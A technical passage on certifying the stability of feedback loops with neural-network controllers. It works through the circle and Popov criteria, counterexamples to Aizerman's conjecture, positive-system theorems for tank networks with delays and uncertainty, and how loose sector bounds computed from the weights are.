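V' + (u − γ1·y)(γ2·y − u) < 0

for all x and u that are not both zero, because the second term is nonnegative inside the sector. With V' = 2xᵀP(Ax + Bu) and y = Cx, the left side is a quadratic form in x and u. It is negative exactly when the following matrix is negative definite:

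[ AᵀP + PA − γ1γ2·CᵀC, PB + ½(γ1+γ2)·Cᵀ ; BᵀP + ½(γ1+γ2)·C, −1 ] ≺ 0.

This condition is linear in P, so it is a linear matrix inequality and standard software can search for P efficiently. Setting γ1 = −k and γ2 = k gives the version for the small-gain theorem.

By the Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov lemma, under mild assumptions on the plant, the inequality has a suitable solution P if and only if the circle condition holds at every frequency. It is easy to see that such a P implies the circle condition. Along a sinusoidal motion, V returns to its old value after each period, so V' averages to zero and P drops out. Only the sector term is left, and its average gives the circle condition. It is harder to prove that the circle condition guarantees a P. Yakubovich proved a first version in 1962. A year later Kalman, in *Lyapunov Functions for the Problem of Lur'e in Automatic Control*, proved a stronger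 one and gave a procedure for computing the Lyapunov function.

A frequency condition is quicker to check by hand, but the Lyapunov function also works when the sector is only local. Scholl (2026), in *A Lyapunov-Based Perspective on Absolute Stability*, gives the example

x1' = x2, x2' = x1 + u, y = x1 + x2, u = −2·tanh(y),

which is the upright pendulum without friction and with a better sensor. It has two further equilibria, at x1 = ±1.915. For |y| below 1.915 the controller lies in the sector [−2, −1], and the matrix calculation gives V = ½(x1 + x2)². Every start with |x1 + x2| < 1.915 therefore returns to the origin. This can be confirmed directly, since the equations imply y' = y − 2·tanh(y). The estimate is exact here, though Scholl built the example to make it so.

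Scholl also covers controllers that touch the edge of the sector, as tanh controllers do at zero. For the plant 1/(s+1)³, the graph of the controller u = −4·tanh(y) touches the line −4y at the origin, so the strict form of the circle criterion doesn't apply. Scholl's version does, because it allows the gap between the graph and the line to be zero at the origin as long as the gap opens up in a controlled way elsewhere.

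### The Popov criterion

V. M. Popov's criterion closes the remaining distance from 4 to 8, at the price of one more assumption: φ must not change with time. Let A be Hurwitz and let φ lie in [0, k]. The loop is stable if there is a number q ≥ 0 such that

Re[(1 + iqω)·G(iω)] > −1/k

at every frequency, again with a margin. For q = 0 this is the circle condition, so the Popov criterion can never do worse on such a sector.

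In the example, q = 1 is the right choice because the factor 1 + iω cancels one of the three in the denominator:

Re[(1 + iω)/(1 + iω)³] = Re[1/(1 + iω)²] = (1 − ω²)/(1 + ω²)².

The minimum is −2/16 = −1/8, at ω² = 3. The Popov criterion therefore guarantees stability for every k below 8, which is exactly the range of stable constant gains. The loop with gain 8 oscillates at the same frequency, ω = √3.

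The proof adds the integral of the nonlinearity to the quadratic function, a form that Lur'e and Postnikov had introduced in 1944:

V = xᵀPx + 2q·∫φ(s) ds, with s running from 0 to y.

The integral is never negative, because φ(s) has the same sign as s. Its rate of change is φ(y)·y', which is again a quadratic expression in x and u = −φ(y), so the condition on V' is another matrix inequality:

[ AᵀP + PA, PB − Cᵀ − q·AᵀCᵀ ; BᵀP − C − q·CA, −2/k − 2q·CB ] ≺ 0.

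If φ changed with time, V' would also contain the integral of the rate at which φ itself changes. A sector does not limit that rate.

The small-gain and circle certificates still hold if the network's weights change on a schedule, but Popov's may not. Suppose the controller for 1/(s+1)³ switches between u = −7y and u = 0 every 1.25 units of time. Either setting alone gives a stable loop, and every fixed φ in [0, 7] passes the Popov test. Yet the motion grows without limit, because each full cycle of 2.5 time units stretches one direction of the state space by a factor of about 1.17, as multiplying out the two matrix exponentials shows. The true limit on the gain for time-varying controllers therefore lies between 4 and 7.

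Popov published his criterion in 1959 and presented it at an international congress in 1960. According to Kuznetsov and colleagues, M. A. Aizerman doubted the result and asked the young Rosenwasser to find the gap in the proof, but Rosenwasser confirmed that it was correct. Popov did not originally use Lyapunov functions, but in 1961 he showed that his condition holds whenever a function of the Lur'e–Postnikov form exists. The Yakubovich–Kalman lemma gave the converse. Zames later derived the condition from input-output arguments, treating 1 + qs as a "multiplier" that exploits what is known about the nonlinearity. Integral quadratic constraints generalise that idea.

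The three tests thus give different limits for the same plant: 1, 4 and 8. Take the network controller u = −6·tanh(y), whose tightest sector is [−6, 0]. Neither the small-gain theorem nor the circle criterion can prove the loop stable, and the sector cannot be narrowed any further. The Popov criterion proves global stability from the same sector. It is therefore worth trying a less conservative test before working on a tighter sector.

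### Aizerman's conjecture

In the example, checking constant gains would have given the right answer at once. In 1949 Aizerman conjectured that if the loop is stable under u = κy for every constant κ in a sector, it is stable for every static nonlinearity in that sector. Narendra and Taylor (1973), in *Frequency Domain Criteria for Absolute Stability*, remark that a proof would largely have settled the problem of stability for such nonlinear systems. The conjecture holds for some classes of plant, including positive systems such as the tanks, but it is false in general. In 1952 N. N. Krasovsky published a counterexample with only two states, in which some motions go to infinity.

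A loop can also fail by oscillating. Consider two identical, lightly damped springs, where the command pushes the first, the velocity of the first pushes the second, and the sensor reads the velocity of the second:

v'' + 0.2v' + v = u
w'' + 0.2w' + w = v', y = w'.

The controller is a ReLU network with two neurons,

π(y) = 1 − ReLU(20y + 1) + ReLU(20y − 1).

It equals −20y for |y| ≤ 0.05 and stays at −1 or 1 beyond that, so its sector is [−20, 0].

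Every constant gain in this sector gives a stable loop. The transfer function is G(s) = s²/(s² + 0.2s + 1)², so under u = −ky the eigenvalues satisfy (s² + 0.2s + 1)² = −ks². Taking the square root and dividing by s gives

s + 1/s = −0.2 ± i√k.

The real part of the left side is Re(s)·(1 + 1/|s|²), which has the same sign as Re(s), so Re(s) is negative for every k ≥ 0. The origin is also the only equilibrium of the loop with the network, and it is locally asymptotically stable because the network acts as a constant gain of −20 near the origin.

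But if the loop starts near v = 0.31, v' = −0.17, w = −1.50, w' = 0, it never comes to rest. The measurement swings between about −0.98 and 0.98 with a period of about 11.9, while the command jumps between −1 and 1. One can find this oscillation by treating the command as a square wave, summing the plant's response to each harmonic, and solving for the period at which y crosses zero exactly when the command switches. The real command takes less than a tenth of a time unit to switch, which hardly changes the result. The oscillation is itself stable, since small deviations from it shrink by at least about a quarter every half period.

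Kuznetsov and colleagues call such an oscillation hidden, because no motion that starts close to an equilibrium leads to it. Simulations that start near the origin all converge, and the loop also converges when any linear gain replaces the network. An engineer who ran both tests would miss the oscillation, however many gains and small disturbances they tried.

The describing function method, an approximation that engineers often use, makes the conjecture plausible. It assumes that the measurement in an oscillating loop is a pure sinusoid. A static nonlinearity then acts on that sinusoid like a constant gain from its sector, so the method predicts no oscillation if the loop is stable for every constant gain in the sector. *Scenario of the Birth of Hidden Attractors in the Chua Circuit* (2017) suggests that this may be why Aizerman, and later Kalman, put forward their conjectures. In the spring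 example, the measurement is far from a pure sinusoid because its component at three times the fundamental frequency is about two thirds as large as the fundamental component.

The sector tests don't make this mistake. Here are the limits on k for both plants, with φ in [0, k] except in the first row, where the sector is [−k, k]:

| Test | 1/(s+1)³ | two springs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small-gain theorem | 1 | 0.04 |
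| Circle criterion | 4 | 0.32 |
| Popov criterion | 8 | 0.32 |
| Constant gains only | 8 | no limit |

For the springs, Re G(iω) has two equally deep minima, at frequencies of about 0.84 and 1.19. Any Popov term that raises one lowers the other, so the Popov criterion does not improve on the circle criterion. All three tests correctly fail to certify the sector [−20, 0]. Some of the gap between 0.32 and 20 may still be due to conservatism, but finding the loop stable at every linear gain tried does not show that a failed test was too strict.

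In 1957, R. E. Kalman strengthened the conjecture's hypothesis by requiring the slope of the nonlinearity at every point, and not just the ratio φ(y)/y, to be a stable constant gain. This version is true for plants with up to three states but false for four or more. Narendra and Taylor cite counterexamples by R. E. Fitts that oscillate, and Kuznetsov and colleagues mention others in models of aircraft flutter and of a steam-engine governor. The two-neuron controller is also a counterexample. Its slope is −20 or 0, both stable gains, everywhere except at its two corners, and rounding the corners slightly does not remove the oscillation. Counterexamples with only two states exist for controllers that update their command at discrete time steps, as digital hardware does.

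## Positive systems, where two matrix checks are enough

Aizerman's conjecture is true for the three tanks, although it fails for the two springs. Drummond and colleagues proved it in 2022 for every loop in which B and C have no negative entries and no controller in the sector can drive the state negative. To show that such a loop is stable, it is enough to check the signs of a matrix at the lower slope and the eigenvalues of a matrix at the upper slope, so an engineer doesn't have to try every constant gain in the sector.

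### The theorem and its proof

The loop is x' = Ax + BΦ(Cx, t), where B and C have nonnegative entries and Φ may change with time. If A + Bγ1C is Metzler and A + Bγ2C is Hurwitz, then for every Φ in the sector [γ1, γ2], a state that starts nonnegative stays nonnegative and decays exponentially to zero. The exponential bound holds with the same constants K and α for all these Φ.

The lower slope keeps the state nonnegative. Suppose xi is the first entry to reach zero, while the others are still nonnegative. Then y = Cx is nonnegative, so the sector gives Φ(y, t) ≥ γ1·y. Multiplying by B keeps the direction of the inequality, because B has no negative entries, and row i of the loop becomes

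xi' ≥ sum over j ≠ i of (A + Bγ1C)ij·xj ≥ 0.

The diagonal term is missing because xi = 0, and the remaining coefficients are nonnegative because the matrix is Metzler. So xi cannot pass below zero. (If the rate is exactly zero at that moment, this argument is a little too quick. Drummond and colleagues also sketch a proof by comparison: x never falls below the solution of the linear loop z' = (A + Bγ1C)z with the same start.)

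The upper slope then bounds the motion from above. Since y stays nonnegative, Φ(y, t) ≤ γ2·y, and therefore

x' ≤ Mx, with M = A + Bγ2C.

The off-diagonal entries of M are at least as large as those of A + Bγ1C, so M is Metzler as well as Hurwitz. There is then a vector v with positive entries and a number ε > 0 such that vᵀM ≤ −εvᵀ. Take V = vᵀx. Along every motion,

V' = vᵀx' ≤ vᵀMx ≤ −εvᵀx = −εV,

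so V(t) ≤ e^(−εt)·V(0). For a nonnegative state, V lies between the smallest and the largest entry of v times the sum of the xi, so the state itself decays at the same rate.

Each step needs nonnegativity. For a negative measurement, the two lines swap and γ2·y is no longer an upper bound. A negative entry in B would reverse the inequality in its row. If the state could have entries of both signs, vᵀx could be zero far from the origin, and vᵀM ≤ −εvᵀ would not give vᵀMx ≤ −εvᵀx. The theorem does not cover the two springs because a spring's restoring force puts −v in the equation for v'', where v is now a displacement. This puts −1 off the diagonal of A, and no slope of the controller changes that entry.

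Both conditions are also necessary, because the sector contains the linear controllers u = γ1·y and u = γ2·y. If the Metzler check fails, u = γ1·y drives some state negative. If the Hurwitz check fails, u = γ2·y allows a nonnegative trajectory that doesn't decay. The theorem is therefore exact for the sector, and any conservatism comes from replacing the network with the sector.

Parts of the result are older. *The input-output version of Aizerman's conjecture* (Gil' and Ailon, 1998) proved a version for systems with a positive impulse response. *On absolute stability of positive systems* (Churilova, 2010) showed that the conjecture holds for control systems that keep the state nonnegative. According to Drummond and colleagues, that proof covers only controllers in which each command depends on a single measurement of its own, and it establishes convergence but not a rate. *The Yakubovich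 S-Lemma Revisited* (2022) gives another proof for Metzler A and a lower slope of zero. It also shows that any two motions approach each other exponentially if the nonlinearity's own slope stays between zero and the upper slope, as in Kalman's conjecture.

### The admissible sector of the three tanks

For the tanks,

A + γBC = [−5 3 1; 2 −5 1; 3 1 −4] + γ·[0.15 0.5 0.5; 0.3 1 1; 0.12 0.4 0.4].

A negative γ lowers every off-diagonal entry. The entry 1 + γ, which is the effect of tank 3 on tank 2, reaches zero first, so the Metzler check requires γ1 ≥ −1. The controller u = −1.5y violates this limit. If tank 3 holds one unit and the other two are empty, tank 2 receives liquid at rate 1 while the controller draws it out at rate 1.5, so tank 2's content would fall below zero.

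For the Hurwitz check, the determinant is enough:

det(−A − γBC) = 45 − 63.11γ.

As γ rises from a stable value, a Metzler matrix loses stability when a real eigenvalue crosses zero, which is also where its determinant is zero. This happens at γ2 = 45/63.11 ≈ 0.713, so the check requires γ2 to be below that value. At the limit, a constant command of 1 eventually produces a measurement of 63.11/45 ≈ 1.40, and a controller with slope 0.713 turns that measurement back into a command of 1, so the tank levels stay constant instead of falling.

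The theorem thus certifies every sector with −1 ≤ γ1 ≤ γ2 < 0.713. The tight sector of the two-neuron controller, [−0.4, −0.2], passes easily. The sector that Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues give for their own trained network on this plant, [−0.91, 0.91], fails because the tanks overflow under u = 0.91y. This failure doesn't show that the trained network is unsafe, since the network presumably behaves very differently from u = 0.91y.

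For the sector [−0.4, −0.2], v = (1, 1, 1) works because the columns of A − 0.2BC add up to −0.114, −1.38 and −2.38. V is then the total amount of liquid, but the guaranteed decay rate is only 0.114. Weights of about (1, 0.92, 0.61) raise it to 1.42. No larger rate can hold for the whole sector, because the linear loop u = −0.2y decays at that rate. Without control the rate is 1.10. Drummond and colleagues show that weights attaining the best rate exist whenever A + Bγ2C is irreducible, which for the tanks means that liquid in any tank can reach any other, directly or through the third.

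The same V also bounds the effect of a leak into the tanks from outside. With an extra inflow d ≥ 0, V' ≤ −1.42V + vᵀd, so V eventually settles at or below vᵀd/1.42. Sensor errors are harder to handle because a sensor that reads too high makes the controller draw out liquid that isn't there. Drummond and colleagues' version with disturbances therefore requires an inflow large enough to make up for it.

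At the limit γ2 = 45/63.11, the exponential guarantee no longer holds, but the state stays bounded in proportion to its starting value. If the controller stays strictly below the upper line for every y > 0, as u = (45/63.11)·tanh(y) does, the state still converges to zero.

### Comparison with the small-gain theorem and the circle criterion

The small-gain theorem gives the tanks the same limit, because their peak gain is 1.40 and 1/1.40 is again 0.713. This is no coincidence. Rantzer (2012), in *Distributed Control of Positive Systems*, shows that a stable plant with a nonnegative impulse response h(t) = Ce^(At)B amplifies no sinusoid more than it amplifies a constant. The proof for one input and one output takes one line:

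|G(iω)| = |∫h(t)·e^(−iωt) dt| ≤ ∫h(t) dt = G(0).

*Robust stability and stabilization of uncertain linear positive systems* (2012) likewise concludes that whether a network of positive systems is stable depends only on the static gains of its parts.

For a symmetric sector, then, the theorem can't certify a wider range than the small-gain theorem. It also applies only to plants that are already stable without the controller. If γ1 = −γ2, then A lies between A + Bγ1C and A + Bγ2C entry by entry, so A must itself be Metzler and Hurwitz. In the first application to neural controllers, Montazeri Hedesh and Siami always compute symmetric sectors, so their A must meet both conditions, even though, as they point out, the theorem doesn't require A to be Metzler in general.

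Their example has two states, both measured, and one command:

A = [−5 1; 3 −5], B = [0.5; 1], C the identity, slopes ±[2.75 1.47].

The off-diagonal entries at the lower slope are 0.265 and 0.25, and the eigenvalues at the upper slope are about −0.42 and −6.74, so the loop passes. (The matrix and eigenvalues printed in the paper belong to smaller slopes, about ±[0.83 1.18]. The conclusion is the same either way.)

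The theorem does better than the small-gain test when the sector is not symmetric about zero. For the tanks, the theorem certifies the sector [−1, 0.5] directly. The smallest symmetric sector that contains it is [−1, 1], and the small-gain test fails there because 1 × 1.40 exceeds 1. The theorem can also certify a plant that is unstable on its own, if the sector's upper slope is negative enough to stabilise it.

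The circle criterion is harder to improve on because it centres the sector first. Moving the midpoint gain m into the plant gives A + mBC, which is again Metzler and Hurwitz if the sector passes the two checks. The centred plant therefore also has its peak gain at zero frequency, and the circle condition reduces to requiring that A + Bγ2C be Hurwitz. For [−1, 0.5], the centred peak gain is 1.04 and the half-width is 0.75, so their product is 0.78 and the loop passes. Drummond and colleagues acknowledge that with one measurement and one command, their stability condition is equivalent to the one behind the circle criterion. In that case, the theorem adds a guarantee that the state stays nonnegative and makes the calculation much easier.

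The theorem improves more on the circle criterion when there are several measurements and commands. The circle criterion requires stability for every gain matrix within a certain distance of the midpoint, while the theorem requires it only for gain matrices between γ1 and γ2 entry by entry. Drummond and colleagues computed the largest σ for which each method could certify the sector from 0 to σ times the identity. In one example, A is diag(−1, −10, −100) with 0.01 added to every entry, and three commands each act on one state. The largest σ is 19.3 with the circle criterion and 89.9 with the theorem. In the other two examples, the theorem raises the limit from 0.916 to 0.924 and from 0.80 to 2.02. Zames–Falb multipliers, a more laborious frequency-domain method, give the same limits as the theorem to three digits in all three examples, but they require a controller that is fixed in time and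 has bounded slope everywhere.

The theorem covers only nonnegative starting states, but with a single measurement and a single command, the loop is stable from every starting state if the sector condition also holds for negative y. Along any motion, the command equals κ(t)·y, where κ(t) = π(y)/y lies between γ1 and γ2, so the motion solves the linear equation x' = (A + κ(t)BC)x. Any starting state is the difference of two nonnegative states. By linearity, the motion is then the difference of two nonnegative motions, and V shrinks along both.

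With an output bias of 0.1, the shifted two-neuron controller lies in the sector [−0.4, 0] for deviations of both signs. That sector passes both checks, so the loop also converges when the tanks start emptier than the equilibrium, a case that shifting the equilibrium left out.

### Uncertain plants and delays

Montazeri and Siami extended the theorem in October 2025 to plants whose parameters are known only within intervals. Let every entry of A lie between the corresponding entries of a lower matrix A⁻ and an upper matrix A⁺. For nonnegative states,

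(A⁻ + Bγ1C)x ≤ x' ≤ (A⁺ + Bγ2C)x,

so the proof goes through if A⁻ + Bγ1C is Metzler and A⁺ + Bγ2C is Hurwitz. Two checks cover all the plants in the interval, because raising an entry of a Metzler matrix can never make it more stable. Suppose that every entry of the tanks' A is uncertain by ±0.1. For [−0.4, −0.2], the smallest off-diagonal entry at the lower end is still 0.5, and the weights (1, 0.92, 0.61) still give a decreasing V at the upper end.

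Their second extension is to delays. The plant is now

x'(t) = A0·x(t) + A1·x(t−τ) + B·π(Cx(t−τ)),

so part of the plant's own dynamics and the whole command arrive τ seconds late. The conditions are that A0 is Metzler, that B, C and A1 + Bγ1C have no negative entries, and that A0 + A1 + Bγ2C is Hurwitz. The delay τ appears in none of them.

To see why, picture the delayed terms as liquid travelling through a pipe. A longer pipe holds more liquid, but it doesn't create any. Write N = A1 + Bγ2C, choose v so that vᵀ(A0 + N) ≤ −εvᵀ, and let w = Nᵀv. Then

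V' ≤ −εV(t) − wᵀx(t) + wᵀx(t−τ).

Let W be the sum of V and the contents of the pipe, the integral of wᵀx(s) from s = t−τ to t. The integral's rate of change is wᵀx(t) − wᵀx(t−τ), which cancels the last two terms, so W' ≤ −εV for any τ.

This proves convergence, but Montazeri and Siami's proof has a gap in the step to an exponential rate. They use an inequality that holds only when V is at its highest value over the last τ seconds, and claim that such times are dense. If V decreases steadily, there are no such times. An earlier theorem in *Exponential Stability of Homogeneous Positive Systems of Degree One With Time-Varying Delays* (Feyzmahdavian, Charalambous and Johansson, 2013) closes the gap. It shows that the linear system z'(t) = A0·z(t) + N·z(t−τ), with A0 Metzler and N nonnegative, is exponentially stable for all bounded delays if and only if some positive vector ξ makes every entry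 of (A0 + N)ξ negative. Since A0 + N is Metzler, this condition is equivalent to A0 + N being Hurwitz. The theorem applies to the loop because z bounds its state from above.

The delay does affect the speed of convergence. Montazeri and Siami's example has A0 = [−8 2 1; 3 −10 2; 1 2 −8], A1 with every entry equal to 3, and B and C with every entry equal to 1. Without a controller or a delay, the system is unstable, with an eigenvalue of 4. Their network lies in the sector [−3, −2.44] for measurements between 0 and 4.5. Under the gain −2.44, the formula of Feyzmahdavian and colleagues gives a decay rate of 3.32 without delay, 0.49 with a delay of 2 seconds and 0.067 with a delay of 16 seconds. With the 16-second delay the loop is stable, but it converges so slowly that an operator might well regard it as a failure.

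The example also meets the conditions with very little margin. The lower slope of −3 cancels A1 exactly, so A1 + Bγ1C is zero and any steeper slope would fail. In the interval version, the entries of A0 and A1 may each be up to 0.5 larger, and the upper slope must then be below −2.33.

The condition on A1 + Bγ1C is the most restrictive part of the delay theorem. If the lower slope γ1 is negative, the controller can only weaken delayed feedback that the plant already has. The undelayed part A0 must itself be stable, since A0 + N can't be Hurwitz otherwise. If we delay only the command in the running example, A1 is zero and the condition becomes γ1 ≥ 0. The controller then must not draw out any liquid, because it could be acting on an old reading from a tank that has since emptied.

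That loop is nevertheless stable. A constant delay changes the phase of a sinusoid but not its amplitude, so the small-gain calculation 1.40 × 0.4 = 0.56 holds for every constant delay. Feyzmahdavian and colleagues give a second test that takes absolute values of the delayed terms and does not require the linear system to be positive. For a delayed gain u = κy on the tanks, the test guarantees stability for |κ| < 0.713, even when the delay varies. Failing the Metzler condition here means that the linear model may predict negative tank contents, but it isn't evidence of instability.

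The network's sector holds only up to y = 4.5, so the starting state matters too. The largest entry of x never increases in this example, even for the worst plant in the interval, because each row of the bounding matrix sums to −0.32. If all three entries start at or below 1.5, the measurement therefore stays within 4.5. Starting with y = 4.5 isn't enough on its own. If the first state holds all 4.5 units, the worst plant with a gain of −2.44 makes the measurement initially grow at a rate of 0.68y and leave the range. Montazeri and Siami leave this analysis to another paper, but they state their theorem for combined delay and uncertainty as a global result, which a local sector can't support.

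### The benchmark

Montazeri and Siami simulated four plants from the interval with no delay, starting each from 100 states, and every trajectory converged. They also report convergence with delays of 0.2, 2, 8 and 16 seconds, including from initial histories with negative entries, which the theorem doesn't cover.

For the comparison, they built a baseline from Yin and colleagues' method. It gives every neuron its own sector, adds quadratic constraints for the delay and the uncertain entries, and searches for a Lyapunov function by semidefinite programming, which is optimisation over matrices subject to matrix inequalities. The baseline works in discrete time and stores the delayed states and commands as extra states. They ran it on the interval plant in two configurations:

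| Time step | Delay | Delay in steps | Positivity test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 s | 0.7 s | 7 | 53 microseconds |
| 0.01 s | 0.07 s | 7 | 56 microseconds |

The baseline certified only one of the two configurations, in 2.22 seconds. The paper reports a slowdown of up to 10⁵, but these times give a factor of about 40,000. In their 2024 paper, Montazeri Hedesh and Siami measured 25 microseconds against 0.68 seconds for a network with layers of 10, 10 and 1 neurons.

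The speed advantage is real, since checking the signs and eigenvalues of a 3×3 matrix takes little computation. The failed certificate is weaker evidence. Both configurations have a delay of seven steps, so the benchmark doesn't show how the baseline would perform with a 0.7-second delay at the finer time step, where the delay line alone would grow from 28 states to 280. The baseline's matrix inequality also contains an error as printed. The matrix has to be negative definite, but the term for the delayed signal is positive and nothing offsets it, so no solution exists. The program that produced the certificate must have used a different inequality. The baseline also solves a harder problem, because it doesn't require the plant to be positive.

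### Which plants qualify

Positive systems are common wherever the state counts or measures an amount. Rantzer lists transportation networks, chemical reactions, ecology, economics and power systems, along with Markov chains, whose states are probabilities. Compartment models, which describe how a substance moves between well-mixed containers or how a population moves between groups, are also positive systems. The linear Lyapunov function vᵀx is especially useful for large networks because it has only n terms for n states, while a quadratic one generally has about n². In Rantzer's example, a transportation network of four buffers, checking the inequality for each buffer requires only the flow rates to and from its neighbours.

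Mechanical systems mostly don't qualify. The rightmost eigenvalue of a Metzler matrix is always real, so a linear loop whose slowest motion is a decaying oscillation can't be positive in any coordinates. The two checks give the following limits for the plants so far:

| Plant | Metzler check | Hurwitz check | Possible sectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three tanks | γ1 ≥ −1 | γ2 < 0.713 | within [−1, 0.713) |
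| Three tanks, delayed command | γ1 ≥ 0 | γ2 < 0.713 | within [0, 0.713) |
| Tanks in a row, 1/(s+1)³ | γ1 ≥ 0 | γ2 < 1 | within [0, 1) |
| Interval plant, no delay | γ1 ≥ −4 | γ2 < −2.33 | within [−4, −2.33) |
| Interval plant, any delay | γ1 ≥ −3 | γ2 < −2.33 | within [−3, −2.33) |
| Upright pendulum | γ1 ≥ −1 | γ2 < −1 | none |

The tanks in a row show that a positive plant isn't enough for the theorem to apply. The sensor reads the last tank and the controller acts on the first, so if the controller draws out liquid, its command can exceed what the first tank holds. The sector [−0.5, 0] therefore fails the theorem's conditions, although even the small-gain theorem certifies it.

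Requiring B and C to be nonnegative also excludes some ordinary hardware. A pump that moves liquid from one tank to another has a negative entry in B for the tank it empties, and a sensor that reads the difference between two levels has a negative entry in C. Montazeri Hedesh and Siami call this one of the less restrictive assumptions because the theorem leaves A free, but A is free only when the lower slope γ1 has a positive entry. Otherwise, the off-diagonal entries of A are at least as large as those of A + Bγ1C, which must be Metzler, so A must be Metzler too. Controllers that stabilise a plant by opposing the measurement have negative slopes, so for them the plant must be positive in open loop.

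## Sector bounds computed from the weights, and how loose they are

The two matrix checks need a sector, which an engineer who knows the network's weights can calculate with a few matrix multiplications. This sector is always valid, but it can be many times wider than the tight sector, mostly because the simplest calculation discards the signs of the weights.

### The weight-product bound

Montazeri Hedesh and Siami consider networks without biases whose activation function φ lies in a sector [a1, a2]. Let c = max(|a1|, |a2|), so that |φ(v)| ≤ c·|v| for every v. For ReLU and tanh, c = 1. For a matrix W, |W| denotes the matrix of the absolute values of its entries.

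For a nonnegative measurement y, the first layer satisfies |W(1)y| ≤ |W(1)|y, entry by entry, so its outputs satisfy |ω(1)| ≤ c|W(1)|y. The second layer multiplies by W(2) and applies φ again, which gives |ω(2)| ≤ c|W(2)||ω(1)| ≤ c²|W(2)||W(1)|y. Continuing through all q hidden layers and the output weights gives

−Γy ≤ π(y) ≤ Γy, with Γ = c^q·|W(q+1)|···|W(2)||W(1)|.

The two-neuron controller has input weights 1 and 1 and output weights −0.4 and 0.2, so Γ = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 and the bound is [−0.6, 0.6]. The tight sector is [−0.4, −0.2]. The theorem assumes zero biases, and one neuron has a bias of −1, but the argument still works because ReLU(y − 1) lies between 0 and y.

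Each inequality in the argument loosens the bound. Replacing φ(v) by the bound c·|v| ignores the sign of the activation, so the bound allows a ReLU to output −v. It also ignores saturation, so the bound allows a tanh to grow without limit. For the pendulum controller −0.3·tanh(10y), the bound allows any command between −3y and 3y at every tilt y, although at a tilt of 1 radian the command is only −0.3y. Replacing |Wω| by |W||ω| ignores cancellation between neurons. For example, two neurons with input weight 1, no bias, and output weights 5 and −5 cancel exactly, so adding them to a network doesn't change the controller, but it increases Γ by 10.

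For the two-neuron controller, the whole gap comes from discarding signs. When y ≥ 0, the first neuron contributes exactly −0.4y and the second contributes between 0 and 0.2y. Adding these gives the tight sector [−0.4, −0.2]. Taking absolute values replaces the two contributions with ±0.4y and ±0.2y.

On the three tanks, the wider sector still passes both checks because it lies within [−1, 0.713), but it guarantees a decay rate of only 0.17. The tight sector guarantees 1.42, and the tanks drain at a rate of 1.10 with no controller.

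The three-neuron controller's output weights are −0.4, 0.4 and −0.2, so Γ = 1, and the tanks fail the Hurwitz check at a slope of 1. Its tight sector is the same as the two-neuron controller's, so the two get different results only because the test now uses sector bounds computed from their weights.

### The published test

In their two-state example, Montazeri Hedesh and Siami got the slopes ±[2.75 1.47] by applying this bound to a tanh network with layers of 10, 15, 15 and 1 neurons. For comparison, they also computed an older bound, the product of norms, and got 6.45. This bound takes the largest factor by which each layer's weights can stretch a vector and multiplies these factors together.

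The two results are not directly comparable, because Γ has one slope for each measurement and the product of norms multiplies the length of the whole measurement vector. The vector [2.75 1.47] has length 3.12, so if the norms are Euclidean, the weight product is about half as large as the product of norms, 6.45. With slopes ±[g1 g2], the Hurwitz check for this plant requires 3.5g1 + 6.5g2 < 22. The slopes [2.75 1.47] pass, with a left side of 19.2. A bound of 6.45 times the length of y gives slopes of 6.45 for both measurements, which fail the check because the left side is 64.5.

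The loop narrowly passes both checks. Slopes 10 percent larger than [2.75 1.47] would fail the Metzler check, and slopes 15 percent larger would also fail the Hurwitz check. The matrices printed in the paper correspond to smaller slopes, so using them would make it seem that the slopes could grow by two thirds.

The network imitates a linear-quadratic regulator, the linear controller that minimises a weighted sum of squared states and squared commands. For this plant and the paper's weighting, that regulator is about u = −0.11x1 − 0.13x2. If the network imitates it well, the two slopes in the bound [2.75 1.47] are about 26 and 11 times too large.

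A smaller network, with layers of 10, 10 and 1 neurons, has Γ = [2.65 1.61] and a product of norms of 5.83. Montazeri Hedesh and Siami conclude that a designer can add a layer and keep almost the same sector. They also plot a three-layer network trained on a different regulator, about u = −0.39x1 − 1.07x2, and note that the sector fits it more closely. If this is the same 10/10/1 network, two controllers whose gains on x2 differ by a factor of eight have almost the same bound. In that case, Γ mostly reflects the size of the trained weights and only loosely reflects what the controller does.

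The extra layer also raises the running time only slightly, from 25 to 26 microseconds. But the large lead over quadratic-constraint methods may already be out of date. Wang and colleagues split these methods' large matrix inequality into one condition for the plant and another for the network, and prove that the split loses nothing. The network's condition then separates into a chain of smaller conditions, one per layer.

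### How much cancellation costs

The same product of absolute weights appears in the verification of image classifiers, which bounds how far the output can move when every pixel may change by up to ε. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) begin with networks that have no activation functions. The exact radius of the output interval is then |W(L)···W(1)|ε, with the absolute value taken after multiplying. Passing intervals through one layer at a time gives |W(L)|···|W(1)|ε. They call the ratio of the exact radius to the layer-wise radius the tightness, so a tightness of 1 means the layer-wise bound is exact.

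For two layers with random weights and d hidden neurons, the ratio of the expected radii is roughly √(π/(2d)), which is about 0.39 for 10 neurons and 0.056 for 500. The ratio also falls exponentially with depth. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) proves that this happens even in linear networks whose layers don't stretch their inputs. For example, eight layers that each rotate a pair of numbers by 45 degrees return the pair to where it started, but each layer multiplies the layer-wise bound by √2, so the final bound is 16 times too large.

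In a two-layer linear network, each input affects each output through one path per hidden neuron. Mao and colleagues also show that the bound is exact if and only if, for every input-output pair, the products of the weights along these paths all have the same sign. Nonnegative weights satisfy this. *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators* (2019) gives a matching result for nonlinear networks. With positive weights and activations that act on each neuron separately, the Lipschitz constant is the norm of the product of the weight matrices, for standard norms. Without nonnegative weights, the same-sign condition is restrictive, because with d inputs and d outputs a designer can choose only 2d − 1 of the d² signs of the overall map.

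Even then, the weight product gives a symmetric sector. For example, the controller −0.4·ReLU(y) has a single path, so no cancellation can occur, but its bound is still ±0.4.

Training can make the bound tighter, but the network becomes less accurate. Mao and colleagues compared training methods for a four-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Training on the worst perturbed images that a search could find gave an accuracy of 81.2 percent and a tightness of 0.001. Training against the interval bounds themselves raised the tightness to 0.803 and cut the accuracy to 63.0 percent. Controllers are usually much smaller than image classifiers, so one shouldn't expect a factor of 1,000 there. Still, a designer who trains a controller for a small Γ would probably lose some control performance.

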